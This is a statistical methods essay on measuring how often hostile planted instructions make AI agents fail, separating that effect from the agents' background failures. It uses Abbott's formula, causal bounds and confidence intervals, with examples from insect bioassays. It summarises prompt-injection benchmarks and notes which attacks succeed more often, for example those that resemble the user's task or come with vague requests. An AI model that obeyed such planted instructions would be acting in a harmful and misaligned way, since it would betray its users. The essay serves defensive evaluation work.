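The raw rate, the net difference and the corrected rate measure different things, so an evaluator should choose among them based on the decision that depends on the result.

| Figure | In the example | Question | Decision it suits |
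|---|---|---|---|
| Raw treated rate, *p* | 67% | How often does the agent fail when it meets this text? | Whether to use the agent where such texts are common |
| Net difference, *p* − *c* | 32 points | How many extra failures does the text cause per 100 runs? | Whether a filter that blocks the text is worth its cost |
| Corrected rate, (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) | 49% | How often does the text ruin a run that would have been safe? | Which text is more potent, or which agent resists it better, when background rates differ |

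The choice of measure can change which agent looks worse. Suppose a second agent fails 5 of its 100 control runs and 52 of its treated runs. The first agent has the higher raw rate, 67% against 52%, but the second has the larger net difference, 47 points against 32. Their corrected rates, 32/65 and 47/95, both round to 49%. All three comparisons are correct. The first agent is more dangerous to use when the text is present, but removing the text would help the second agent more. If independent action holds for both, they are about equally susceptible to the text itself, and the first agent's extra failures come from its background drift.

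A deployment decision also depends on how often the agent will encounter the treatment. If a share *e* of real runs contains the hostile text, the overall failure rate is *c* + *e*(*p* − *c*). For the first agent and a text that appears in one run in 50, this is 35% + 0.02 × 32 points, or 35.6%. Blocking every hostile text would therefore remove less than one percentage point of failures. An operator who saw only the 67% or the 49% might spend a lot of money on a filter, when the more urgent problem is that the agent fails a third of its tasks without any attack. Replacing the net difference, *p* − *c*, with the corrected rate in this formula would overstate the benefit of a filter.

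The corrected rate is easy to confuse with the share of treated failures that would not have happened without the text. That share is the 32 extra failures divided by all 67 treated failures, or 48%, and it may be useful to someone investigating a failed run. It is close to the corrected rate of 49% here only by coincidence. With the earlier figures of 40 treated and 15 control failures, the share is 25/40, or 63%, while the corrected rate is 25/85, or 29%.

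The correction hides a great deal when the background rate is very high and changes almost nothing when it is near zero. Near zero, the three figures in the table almost coincide, so the choice of formula matters little. In the HarnessSafe benchmark, which had a single clean-source success, the raw rate is 25.8%, the net difference is 25.4 points and the corrected rate is 25.5%.

When every treated run fails, the corrected rate is 100% whatever the background rate is. Belsky and colleagues came close to this with their female bees. After 96 hours the insecticides had killed the bees in all but one of the treated cages, but 46% of the bees sprayed with plain water had died too. A corrected death rate of 100% follows from the formula, but it describes only the 54% of bees that would have been alive without the insecticides. The researchers say the high death rate in the controls complicates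 their conclusions about the later readings.

I therefore want any evaluation that reports a corrected rate to also report the number of failures and total runs in each arm. Readers can calculate every other figure in this section from those counts, which they couldn't recover from "49%" alone.

### Negative results

The corrected rate is negative whenever the treated runs fail less often than the controls. If 33 treated and 35 control runs fail, the corrected rate is −2/65, or about −3%. Since θ is a share of runs, its true value can't be below zero, so an evaluator may want to report 0% instead.

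A small negative result usually means the treatment has little effect and the treated arm happened to fail less often than the control. The evaluator should report the negative value unchanged, because recording it as zero would bias results upward, as in Arike and colleagues' drift scores.

Large negative results need an explanation. One possibility is a fault in the experiment, such as a scorer that misses failures in the treated transcripts. Another is that the treatment really does protect the agent, which contradicts the no-rescue assumption and makes the formula the wrong one to use. Suppose the treatment is a reminder of the rules, and it cuts failures from 35 to 14 in 100. The corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.35)/0.65 = −32%, which isn't the share of anything. The natural figure for a protective treatment is

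share of failures prevented = (*c* − *p*)/*c* = 1 − *p*/*c*,

which gives 1 − 14/35 = 60%. The denominator has changed because a reminder can only help runs that would have failed, just as a hostile text can only harm runs that would have been safe.

The size of a negative corrected rate also means little. The highest possible value is 100%, but the lowest is −*c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the background rate, and it is reached when no treated run fails. That is −54% for a background rate of 35% and −400% for a background rate of 80%, so corrected rates of −50% and +50% do not indicate equally large effects in opposite directions.

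### Putting deaths into the survivor formula

The most common mistake is to put failures into Abbott's formula, which needs survivors. People often write the formula as 1 − T/C, and it is easy to forget that T and C are the numbers of survivors in the treated and control arms. In the example, the mistake gives 1 − 67/35 = −91% instead of 1 − 33/65 = 49%. The opposite mistake, putting survivors into Schneider-Orelli's formula, gives (0.33 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), which is also −91%.

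This mistake appears in *Indoor residual spraying with micro-encapsulated pirimiphos-methyl (Actellic® 300CS) against malaria vectors* (Mashauri, Manjurano and colleagues, 2017), which tested how long an insecticide on house walls in Tanzania kept killing mosquitoes. The methods section gives Abbott's formula as 1 minus the number in the treated test divided by the number in the control, but defines "number" as the number of mosquitoes that died. With that definition, the formula would give −800% if 10% of the control mosquitoes and 90% of the treated ones died.

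They almost certainly didn't calculate it that way. The paper reports that the insecticide killed at least 80% of mosquitoes for months, and the printed definition could produce that figure only if far fewer mosquitoes died on treated walls than on untreated ones. The error is probably only in the description, but anyone who copies the formula and its definition into a spreadsheet will get meaningless results.

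Their design also shows why percentages are safer than counts. In each house they fixed three cones of 20 mosquitoes to the treated walls, but only one to an untreated block. In a hypothetical example where 6 of 60 treated mosquitoes and 18 of 20 control mosquitoes survived, Abbott's formula would give the correct 89% from the percentages but 67% from the counts.

Other papers get the names or the brackets wrong. *Sulfur nanocomposites with insecticidal effect for the control of Bactericera cockerelli* prints Schneider-Orelli's formula, correctly defined in terms of deaths, but calls it Henderson and Tilton's. *Calcium and potassium silicates impact life table parameters of Tuta absoluta* uses the real Henderson-Tilton formula, but multiplies only the ratio by 100, not the 1 before it. As printed, the formula gives 1 − 25 = −24% for a treatment that left a quarter of the expected pests, when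 the result should be 75%. A formula's name is weak evidence of what a researcher calculated, so an evaluator who reports a corrected rate should write the formula out and define every letter in it.

An evaluator using a formula of the form 1 − T/C can avoid most of these mistakes by counting the outcome that the treatment makes less common. An insecticide reduces survival and a hostile text reduces safe runs, so the evaluator counts the surviving insects or the safe runs. A protective reminder reduces failures, so the evaluator counts failures, and the formula gives the share prevented. Sönmez used this approach twice in one study, counting live adults to calculate the death rate and newly emerged insects to calculate the effect on the next generation.

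It also helps to test the spreadsheet on a case with a known answer, such as zero control failures. The correct formula returns the treated rate unchanged, while the version with failures in place of survivors produces a division-by-zero error. Equal failure rates in both arms are a poor test because both versions return zero.

### The same formula in other fields

Psychologists use the same algebra to correct for guessing. Suppose a person has to say which of four screens showed a faint light. Someone who saw nothing will still pick the right screen a quarter of the time. If the person is right in 70% of trials, the corrected detection rate is (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 60%. Correct guesses correspond to background failures, and seeing the light corresponds to the treatment. The number of screens fixes the guessing rate in advance if people guess evenly, but someone evaluating an agent has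 to estimate the background rate from control runs, which adds uncertainty.

In 1997, the psychologist Patricia Cheng derived the same formula in a theory of how people judge causes from what they observe. Cheng defined the causal power of a cause that produces an effect as (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is how often the effect occurs when the cause is present and *c* is how often it occurs when the cause is absent. For a cause that prevents an effect, the power is (*c* − *p*)/*c*, which is also the share of failures that a protective treatment prevents. Both definitions assume that the cause acts independently of whatever else produces the effect.

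## What the corrected rate means if the two causes are not independent

In the running example, 67 of 100 treated runs and 35 of 100 control runs fail. The corrected rate of 49% is a sound estimate of the treatment-alone rate, θ, only if the hostile text and background drift act independently.

Let *r* be the share of runs that each cause would make fail on its own. Adding *c* and θ counts these runs twice, so if the treatment never prevents a failure,

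*p* = *c* + θ − *r*.

Independent action means that the text would ruin the same share of the drifting runs as of the rest, so *r* = *c*θ. In the example, this gives the 17 runs in 100 estimated earlier.

Independence between runs is different from independence between the two causes. Two runs are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. When runs are not independent, the estimated rate is less precise than one from the same number of independent runs. Suppose a server fault ruins ten runs at once. Those runs are not independent, but the hostile text might still ruin the same share of them as of the other runs, in which case the two causes are independent. Separate seeds and fresh environments can make 100 runs independent of one another, but a vague task may still make both drift and obedience to a hostile text more likely.

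### How far the treatment-alone rate can move

Let *q* be the share of drifting runs that the text would also have ruined. Then *r* = *qc*, and

θ = (*p* − *c*) + *qc*.

The evaluator can measure *p* and *c* but not *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. For the running example:

| Share of drifting runs the text would also ruin, *q* | Overlap, *r* | Treatment-alone rate, θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no overlap) | 0% | 32% |
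| 25% | 9% | 41% |
| 49% (independent action) | 17% | 49% |
| 75% | 26% | 58% |
| 100% (full overlap) | 35% | 67% |

The range for θ runs from the net difference to the raw treated rate, so its width always equals the background rate. More runs make the estimates of both ends more precise but don't narrow the range. With a background rate of 2% and a treated rate of 40%, θ lies between 38% and 40%, and the evaluator can ignore whether the causes are independent. With a background rate of 35% and the same treated rate, θ lies between 5% and 40%, so the estimate depends mostly on the independence assumption.

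Possible dependence between the two causes also affects comparisons between agents. The second agent in the earlier comparison has the same corrected rate as the first, 49%, but a background rate of only 5%. Its treatment-alone rate lies between 47% and 52%, while the first agent's could be from 32% to 67%. The claim that the two agents are about equally susceptible to the text therefore depends almost entirely on assuming that the causes act independently in the first agent.

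The equation for *p* also leaves out runs that fail only because the two causes combine. For example, an agent that is losing track of its instructions might recover if it never saw the hostile text, and might ignore that text if it were fully on task, but fail if it reads the text while losing track. Toxicologists call this synergism. Such runs raise *p* but count toward neither *c* nor θ, so if they are common, θ could be below 32%.

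### A reading that does not need independence

An evaluator who can't defend the assumption that the two causes act independently can keep the 49% but describe it as the share of safe control runs that would have failed if the text had been present. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of sufficiency, which they define as the probability that an exposure would produce an outcome in a case where neither occurred.

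Tian and Pearl prove that this probability equals (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) under two conditions:

- The runs in the two arms must be comparable, which random assignment ensures on average.
- The treatment must never prevent a failure. They call this monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention".

If the treatment prevents no failures, the extra failures, *p* − *c*, must all come from the fraction of runs, 1 − *c*, that would have been safe without it. This holds whatever the treatment would have done to the other runs, and even if some of the extra failures also needed a little drift.

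Epidemiologists call the same ratio the relative difference and use it to measure a population's susceptibility to a risk factor. Cheng calls it causal power and interprets it as the effect of a cause when all other causes are absent. That effect is θ, and interpreting the ratio this way does require independence. Tian and Pearl complain that the causal assumptions behind such ratios "are rarely made explicit in the literature on attribution".

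The choice of reading matters when a developer plans to fix the drift. If a new version of the agent never drifts but is otherwise unchanged, the hostile text will make it fail at the treatment-alone rate, θ, which could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. The probability of sufficiency can't narrow this range, because it describes only runs that would have been safe without the text. I think most evaluators should report the 49% as the share of those runs that fail when the text is added, and give 32% to 67% separately as the range for θ.

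### When the treatment can rescue a run

The probability of sufficiency still depends on the no-rescue condition, because each failure the hostile text prevents offsets one that it causes in the total count. Suppose the text prevents failure in 5 of the 35 runs that would have drifted. Then only 30 of the 67 treated failures would have happened anyway. The other 37 come from the 65 runs that would have survived without the text, so the text caused 57% of those runs to fail instead of 49%.

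At most 33 runs could be rescues, because only 33 treated runs ended safely. In that extreme case the text ruined all 65 would-be survivors and saved 33 of the 35 drifting runs. Tian and Pearl give the general bounds on the probability of sufficiency, PS, as

max(0, *p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) ≤ PS ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Linear programming gives the bounds by searching every combination of hidden outcomes that fits the observed rates. The bounds are sharp, which means they can't be tightened without more assumptions or data. In the example, they run from 49% to 100%, and the corrected rate is the lower bound. With a 2% background rate and a 40% treated rate, they run only from 38.8% to 40.8%.

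The same bounds apply to treatments that are meant to help. The protective reminder in the earlier example cut failures from 35 to 14 in 100. Its probability of sufficiency lies between 0% and 14/65, or 22%. The reminder may have caused no failures, or it may have prevented all 35 failures from drift and caused 14 in runs that would have been safe without it. An operator who sees only the drop in failures can't tell which happened, and might want to know before adding the reminder to an agent that handles patient records.

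Records from ordinary use can sometimes show that the text rescues some runs. If it never does, the overall failure rate in use, where only some runs include the text, must lie between the control rate of 35% and the treated rate of 67%. Tian and Pearl point out that this gives a test of the no-prevention assumption. A rate outside the range means either that the text rescues some runs or that the runs in use differ from those in the test, but a rate inside the range doesn't rule out rescue.

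If an agent fails a task without the text and completes it safely with the text, that pair of runs doesn't show that the text lowered the failure rate, because chance produces many such pairs. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, ran coding agents on 40 tasks both normally and with hostile instructions planted in files, terminal output and other places the agents read. They collected one run for each combination of model, task and attack, so a failure that disappears under attack may only reflect chance. Repeating each task several times with and without the text shows whether its failure rate fell.

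Using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair doesn't solve this. The same number can still select different words in the two runs, so the count of apparent rescues depends partly on how the software matches the numbers, which has nothing to do with the text.

### Why drift and attacks may go together

A confusing task is the most obvious reason for positive dependence. An agent that doesn't know exactly what the user wants is more likely to do something wrong on its own, and also has less reason to reject an instruction.

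*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against hostile instructions, supports the second part of this. It used tasks from an existing test set. When requests were fully specified, attacks succeeded at most 25.4% of the time in software-development tasks and 15.3% in shopping tasks, under any combination of attack and defence. When the request left the action open, the success rate reached 77.8% in both groups. Everyday-life tasks did not show this pattern. With GPT-4o mini and no defence, attacks on them succeeded more than 66% of the time however precise the request was. The researchers suggest that the agent made similar tool calls for all of these tasks and so met similar numbers of hostile instructions. To show positive dependence, an evaluator would also need control runs in which vague requests lead to more failures than precise ones without an attack.

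The length of a run might also connect the two causes, because a longer run gives the agent more time to drift and more chances to meet a hostile text. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against models whose attack-free runs were longer, with a correlation of about 0.50, but within models the correlation was about zero. An evaluator correcting the rate for one agent needs the within-model correlation, which gives no evidence that run length makes the two causes dependent.

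Negative dependence arises when drift makes the attack less likely to succeed. An agent that abandons its task early may never open the file containing the hostile text. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) allows for this by measuring attack success only over the places where the agent reached the planted text. A drifting agent may also be unable to carry out a complicated attack. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a language model controlling robots struggled to complete a hostile four-step sequence (pick up, open, place, close) when the instruction arrived through its observations. The study did not measure drift, but a drifting agent would presumably struggle more.

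Rescue is plausible when the hostile text resembles the real task. *On Task, Off Track* found that instructions with a goal close to the user's request often work better than unrelated ones. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the attacker's incorrect result 13.7% of the time on one attempt when the goal was close to the request, compared with 0.8% for a fixed, unrelated goal. Attackers therefore have a reason to write about the user's task. A message that restates the task before adding a false detail could refocus an agent that had drifted, as Ding and colleagues' irrelevant exchanges partly did. I know of no agent study that has counted such rescues.

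Dependence can change θ a great deal without changing the totals. Suppose half the tasks are clear and half are confusing, and that drift and the text act independently within each half. Here are two invented cases with the same background rates:

| | Clear tasks | Confusing tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rate in both cases | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Positive dependence: treatment-alone rate | 40% | 70% | 55% |
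| Positive dependence: treated rate | 46% | 88% | 67% |
| Negative dependence: treatment-alone rate | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
| Negative dependence: treated rate | 64% | 70% | 67% |

In both cases, an evaluator who looks only at the last column sees failure rates of 67% with treatment and 35% without, and calculates a corrected rate of 49%, but the true treatment-alone rate is 55% in one case and 42.5% in the other.

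### Evidence from insects and mites

Toxicologists met the same problem when they mixed two poisons, because an insect that resists one may also resist the other. In 1939 the biostatistician C. I. Bliss added a coefficient of correlated susceptibility to the formula for independent action. With *k* for the coefficient, and the treatment as the stronger of the two causes, the equation becomes

*p* = θ + *c*(1 − θ)(1 − *k*).

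When *k* is 0, this is ordinary independent action. When *k* is 1, the mixture kills only the insects that the stronger poison would have killed on its own. In the running example, θ is 49% at *k* = 0, 60% at *k* = 0.5 and 67% at *k* = 1.

Bliss's equation can't represent negative correlation, and Finney doubted that it described any real biological situation. In 1948, Plackett and Hewlett replaced it with a model in which an insect's tolerances for the two poisons follow a joint normal distribution. Perfect positive correlation again gives the death rate of the stronger poison alone. With perfect negative correlation, the combined death rate is the sum of the two separate rates, up to 100%. For the running example, these two extremes give corrected rates of 67% and 32%, the same as the simple overlap argument.

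Plackett and Hewlett later tested a mixture of DDT and pyrethrins, which are insecticides derived from flowers, on flour beetles. Finney reports that the beetles' tolerances to the two poisons were positively correlated when the researchers applied the mixture as a film, but negatively correlated when they sprayed the beetles directly. Because the direction of dependence changed with the method of delivery, an evaluator should be cautious about assuming that an estimate of dependence for a hostile email also holds for the same words in the agent's memory.

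Faddy, Fenlon and Skirvin (2010), in *Bivariate Stochastic Modeling of Functional Response With Natural Mortality*, compared Abbott's correction with a model that allows dependence between the two causes. They put spider mites on cut plant stems, added one predatory mite to each stem, and counted the survivors after 24 hours. Another 25 stems each held 40 spider mites and no predator. Out of 40 mites, an average of 11.9 disappeared with a predator and 6.9 without one. Abbott's formula, applied to these averages, gives 15%, or 6.0 mites lost to the predator.

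In the alternative model, natural deaths and predation happened together over time, and the rate of predation could depend on how many mites the predator had already eaten and how many were left. The model gave almost the same estimate of total losses as Abbott's formula, but a lower estimate of how much predation there would be without natural deaths.

Abbott's formula can overshoot when a predator has a limited appetite. If the predator eats five mites however many others die, then subtracting 6.9 from 11.9 gives the right answer, 5.0, and dividing by the surviving share wrongly raises it to 6.0. Faddy and colleagues explain that the two causes are dependent because a mite that would die naturally late in the experiment is exposed to more predation than one that would die early. The predator has longer to eat it and may eat faster as the experiment goes on.

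This experiment can't show which estimate is correct, because nobody saw how each mite died. The data also provide little evidence about whether the predator sped up. The coefficient for that effect was 0.057 with a standard error of 0.041, and dropping it made the fit only somewhat worse. The result shows that two models can give similar totals but different estimates of what the treatment would do alone.

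When a hostile email is inserted separately into each run, no shared limit caps the number of runs that fail, so the mechanism doesn't carry over to ordinary failure rates. It could apply to the earlier knowledge-base example, where an agent has a limited number of steps in which to corrupt entries and might corrupt the same number regardless of how many were already wrong.

Faddy and colleagues also treat extra variation in control losses as a warning sign. Losses on their control stems varied 3.1 times as much as they would if each mite died independently with the same probability. They argue that the mites' fates were therefore correlated, which calls into question the independence that Abbott's formula needs. For agents, the equivalent is control failures that cluster in certain tasks. Clustering is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the two causes are dependent, because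 the text might work equally well on tasks with high and low drift.

### What could reveal dependence

We can't tell from failure totals whether the two causes are independent, because a run that fails for both reasons counts only once. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, illustrate a related problem with a hypothetical group of people exposed to radiation. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the exposure. Perhaps the radiation caused six new cases and had no influence on the other 18. Or perhaps it made every case appear five years earlier, which brought six of them within the 20-year limit. The totals are the same under both explanations, but the radiation contributed to a quarter of the cases under the first and all of them under the second.

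Similarly, the hostile text may have caused only 32 of the 67 failures in the treated runs, or all 67. But evaluators have some advantages over epidemiologists, since they can run the same task many times and read what the agent did.

Repeated runs of each task can show whether the text works better where drift is common. In the invented example with positive dependence, correcting each group separately gives 40% for clear tasks and 70% for confusing ones. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) made a similar comparison by plotting the agent's success without an attack against the attack's success for groups of user tasks. Such a plot is a useful start, but if the agent sometimes does what the attacker wants without an attack, the plot should use the corrected rate instead of raw attack success.

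An evaluator making this comparison can easily create a false pattern. If a task's control runs fail unusually often by chance, its estimated background rate will be too high and its corrected rate too low. Across many tasks, these errors look like negative dependence. To avoid this, the evaluator can split each task's control runs in half at random, use one half to sort the tasks into high and low drift, and use the other half to calculate the corrected rates.

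The number of repeats matters too. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 128 attack cases three times per model and harness, more than many benchmarks do. But with three control runs, a task's measured background rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Grouping similar tasks before looking at the results makes better use of a small number of runs.

The evaluator can also narrow the bounds on rescue by working them out separately for each group of tasks and then averaging the results.

 

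*Causality in the Can* (2024), a study of Diet Coke and body fat, takes this approach, which requires a variable that the treatment can't influence. The task qualifies because the evaluator fixes it in advance, but the number of steps in the run doesn't, because the hostile text may change it.

In the invented case of positive dependence, the text can't have turned more than 46% of the clear runs from passes into failures, since only 46% failed. For the confusing runs the limit is 40%, since the rest would have failed anyway. The average is 43% of all runs. Without the text, 65% of all runs would have passed, so the text made at most 43 of every 65 of those fail, or 66%. Without the split, the upper bound was 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another can tighten such bounds too. But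 the split doesn't narrow the range of θ unless the evaluator also assumes independent action within each group, because each group's range is still as wide as its own background rate.

Labelling failures by kind can measure the overlap directly. Suppose drift makes an agent delete the wrong files, while the hostile text makes it upload a customer file. A treated run can then show either failure, both or neither. The same 67 failures in 100 treated runs could break down in these ways:

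| | Both failures | Deletion only | Upload only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 35 | 32 | 33 |
| Independent action | 17 | 18 | 32 | 33 |
| Full overlap | 35 | 0 | 32 | 33 |

Labels also help detect rescue. If 35 control runs but only 20 treated runs contain a wrong deletion, the text probably prevented some deletions.

To check whether two kinds of failure are dependent, the run has to continue after the first failure. If the evaluator stops a run as soon as the agent deletes the wrong file, nobody can see whether it would have uploaded a customer file later. The two kinds of failure must also be distinct, and neither can cause or prevent the other. For example, an agent that has deleted the customer file can't upload it, which would look like negative dependence between the two failures.

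Some benchmarks already record the necessary data. Bai and colleagues had a judge model label each run separately for whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. With GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw harness, the agent completed the task in 92.7% of runs and the attack succeeded in 75.6%, so both must have happened in at least 68% of runs. *When Prompts Control Robots* sorted its runs by joint outcome and found that 12.5% completed both the user's task and the attacker's. A check for only the user's task would have passed all of these runs.

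Each label needs its own background rate, even if it seems specific to the attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes a condition with no attack to measure how often a model does what the attacker wants by chance. On one email-summary task, a small DeepSeek model did what the attacker wanted 2% of the time without an attack and 79% of the time with the strongest simple attack. *On Task, Off Track* does not attribute behaviour to an attack if it already appeared in the attack-free run. This is sensible for counting extra harm, but it discards the overlapping cases an evaluator would need to estimate the dependence between the two causes.

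Treatments of several strengths offer a third source of evidence. An evaluator might insert one, two, five or ten hostile emails and see how the treated rate rises. With a background rate of 35%, the rates would be:

| Treatment-alone rate, θ | Least possible overlap | Independent action | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 41.5% | 35% |
| 30% | 65% | 54.5% | 35% |
| 60% | 95% | 74% | 60% |
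| 90% | 100% | 93.5% | 90% |

With full overlap, weak treatments don't raise the failure rate, because they cause failures only in runs that would have failed from drift anyway. So if even very weak treatments raise the rate, the overlap is probably incomplete.

A toxicologist can test each poison alone, but an evaluator can't switch off drift, so the values in the first column are unknown. Any set of treated rates above the background fits independent action for some values of θ, so the evaluator can rule it out only by assuming a particular shape for the curve that relates θ to strength. Even for poisons, Finney warned that only "very extensive and precise data" could distinguish between degrees of correlation, and he knew of no clear experimental demonstration of simple independent action.

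An evaluator can test for dependence by measuring θ at each strength on tasks that the agent almost never fails without treatment, then using independent action to predict the treated rates on tasks with more drift. A mismatch could mean that the causes are dependent. It could also mean that the low-drift tasks are clearer and make the agent less susceptible to the text, so the evaluator should choose tasks that are as similar as possible apart from their background rate.

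## Putting an interval on the corrected rate

The running example has 67 failures in 100 treated runs, 35 in 100 control runs, and a corrected rate of 49%. If the evaluator repeated the experiment, both counts would change by chance, and so would the corrected rate. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically moves between repetitions. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

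### Both arms add uncertainty

The standard error of the raw treated rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₜ), where *n*ₜ is the number of treated runs. In the example it is 4.7 percentage points. Entomologists commonly kept this error after correcting the rate. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, called the practice invalid because it makes the corrected rate look more reliable than it is. They replaced it with established methods for the ratio of two uncertain quantities.

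The 4.7 points are too few for two reasons. Dividing by 1 − *c* stretches the error along with the rate, and *c* is itself an estimate from a limited number of control runs. With separate arms, *n*_c control runs and θ̂ for the corrected rate, the variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₜ + (1 − θ̂)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*_c] / (1 − *c*)².

The first term comes from the treated arm and the second from the control arm. The factor (1 − θ̂)² is there because *c* appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the corrected rate, so an error in *c* partly cancels. If *c* is one point too high, both are too small, and the corrected rate falls by only about 0.8 points.

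In the example, the two terms are 0.00221 and 0.00059. Dividing their sum by 0.4225 gives 0.0066, and the square root of that is the standard error, 8.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 33% to 65%. An evaluator who kept the old standard error would report 40% to 58%.

A less obvious mistake is to divide by 1 − *c* but treat *c* as exactly known, which gives 7.2 points here. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists on confidence limits, calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. The error is modest in the example because the control arm contributes only about a fifth of the variance, but it grows when there are few control runs. Hoekstra (1988), in *Estimators for the LC50*, made the same objection to Abbott's correction in tests of lethal doses, and preferred to estimate background mortality and the poison's effect in one model.

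Treating a baseline as known can change the conclusion of an agent study. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined methods that read a failed run and name the step where it went wrong. Many of these methods look accurate only because the labelled step tends to fall in the same place. On one of their sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time. They therefore asked whether each method beats the best rule of this kind, whose accuracy corresponds to the background rate.

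Researchers compared ten published results on a benchmark called Who&When with a baseline. They resampled the runs many times, found the best rule again in each sample, and let the method's score vary by chance too. Six results beat the baseline. Eight would have done so if the researchers had treated the baseline as known.

Ignoring the baseline's uncertainty can make a gain look more certain than it is. The original benchmark's best method named the right step in 25.4% of 126 runs, while always naming the first step was right in 15.9%. If the 15.9% were exact, the usual normal approximation would put the gain between about 2 and 17 percentage points. Naagarajan and Streif include the baseline's uncertainty and get an interval of −1 to 19 points, so the method may be no better than always naming the first step.

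### Fieller, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The variance formula uses the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation. This method always gives a symmetric interval, and it can fail badly when the denominator, the share of control runs that survive, is close to zero. If that share could plausibly be zero, the ratio could be almost anything.

Fieller's method, from the 1940s, avoids the approximation by testing one candidate value at a time. Write *s*ₜ and *s*_c for the surviving shares in the treated and control arms, 33% and 65%, and *R* for their true ratio. The corrected rate is 1 minus this ratio. If a candidate *R* is right, then *s*ₜ − *R* × *s*_c should be close to zero, and its standard error is easy to calculate because it involves no division:

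√(*s*ₜ(1 − *s*ₜ)/*n*ₜ + *R*² *s*_c(1 − *s*_c)/*n*_c).

The interval contains every *R* that puts the difference within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Its ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. In the example, the interval for *R* is 0.36 to 0.68, so the interval for the corrected rate is 32% to 64%. It extends 17 percentage points below the estimate and 15 above it.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of the same calculation. Plot the control arm's surviving share on the horizontal axis and the treated arm's on the vertical axis. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Draw an ellipse around the point to show its uncertainty, and the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse give the limits. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines can be as steep as you like,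 and the interval has no finite end.

An infinite interval is correct when the data can't rule out a denominator of zero. Franz cites a theorem that any method which always gives finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than it should. In Franz's simulations, the delta method worked well as long as the denominator's standard error was less than a third of its value. For control runs, this means more than 9*c* survivors, so nine surviving runs always meet the condition, and the example has 65. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, also warn about small samples and small denominators, and they offer an index for checking whether a delta-method interval is reliable.

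The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error. The evaluator draws 100 outcomes at random from the 100 treated runs, with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then does the same for the control runs and calculates a corrected rate from the two samples. Repeating this 10,000 times and cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of results gives the interval. With 100 runs per arm and rates in the middle of the range, this interval will be close to Fieller's.

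Bootstrap resampling can't produce outcomes that never occurred in the original sample. If all 20 treated runs fail, every bootstrap sample also contains 20 failures, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The variance formula also gives an interval of zero width, because both of its terms become zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals can be too narrow even in less extreme cases. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96. They simulated evaluations with known true success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly. They recommend Wilson's interval, a more reliable formula for a single rate, or a simple Bayesian calculation that also works for comparisons.

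Their Bayesian method extends easily to the corrected rate. The evaluator first treats every value of each true rate as equally likely. After 67 failures and 33 safe runs, the treated rate has a beta distribution with parameters 68 and 34. The control rate has a beta distribution with parameters 36 and 66. The evaluator draws a few thousand values from each distribution, computes a corrected rate from every pair of draws, and uses the middle 95% of those corrected rates as the interval.

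| Method, with 100 unpaired runs per arm | 95% interval for the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Keeping the uncorrected error (invalid) | 40% to 58% |
| Treating the background as known (too narrow) | 35% to 63% |
| Variance formula | 33% to 65% |
| Fieller | 32% to 64% |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | about 31% to 63% |

The last three intervals differ by no more than two points at either end, so the choice among them hardly matters in this example. Franz is less worried about the delta method than Bowyer and colleagues are, partly because Franz simulated normally distributed measurements, while they simulated successes and failures, including rates close to 0% and 100%. When safety failures are rare, as they often are, Bowyer and colleagues' warning is more relevant.

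### Using the pairs

So far the two arms have been separate. Suppose instead that the 200 runs form 100 pairs, each with a treated run and a control run of the same task from the same starting state. The totals are unchanged, but the evaluator now also knows how they combine:

| | Control run fails | Control run is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated run fails | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Treated run is safe | 7 | 26 | 33 |
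| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The corrected rate is (39 − 7)/65, which is 49% as before. The 28 pairs in which both runs fail cancel out of the numerator.

Of the 65 control runs that were safe, 39 had treated partners that failed. The text may not have caused all 39 failures, because chance alone can make one run of a pair fail and not the other, as with apparent rescues. Using 39/65, or 60%, as the corrected rate could therefore overstate how often the text causes failures.

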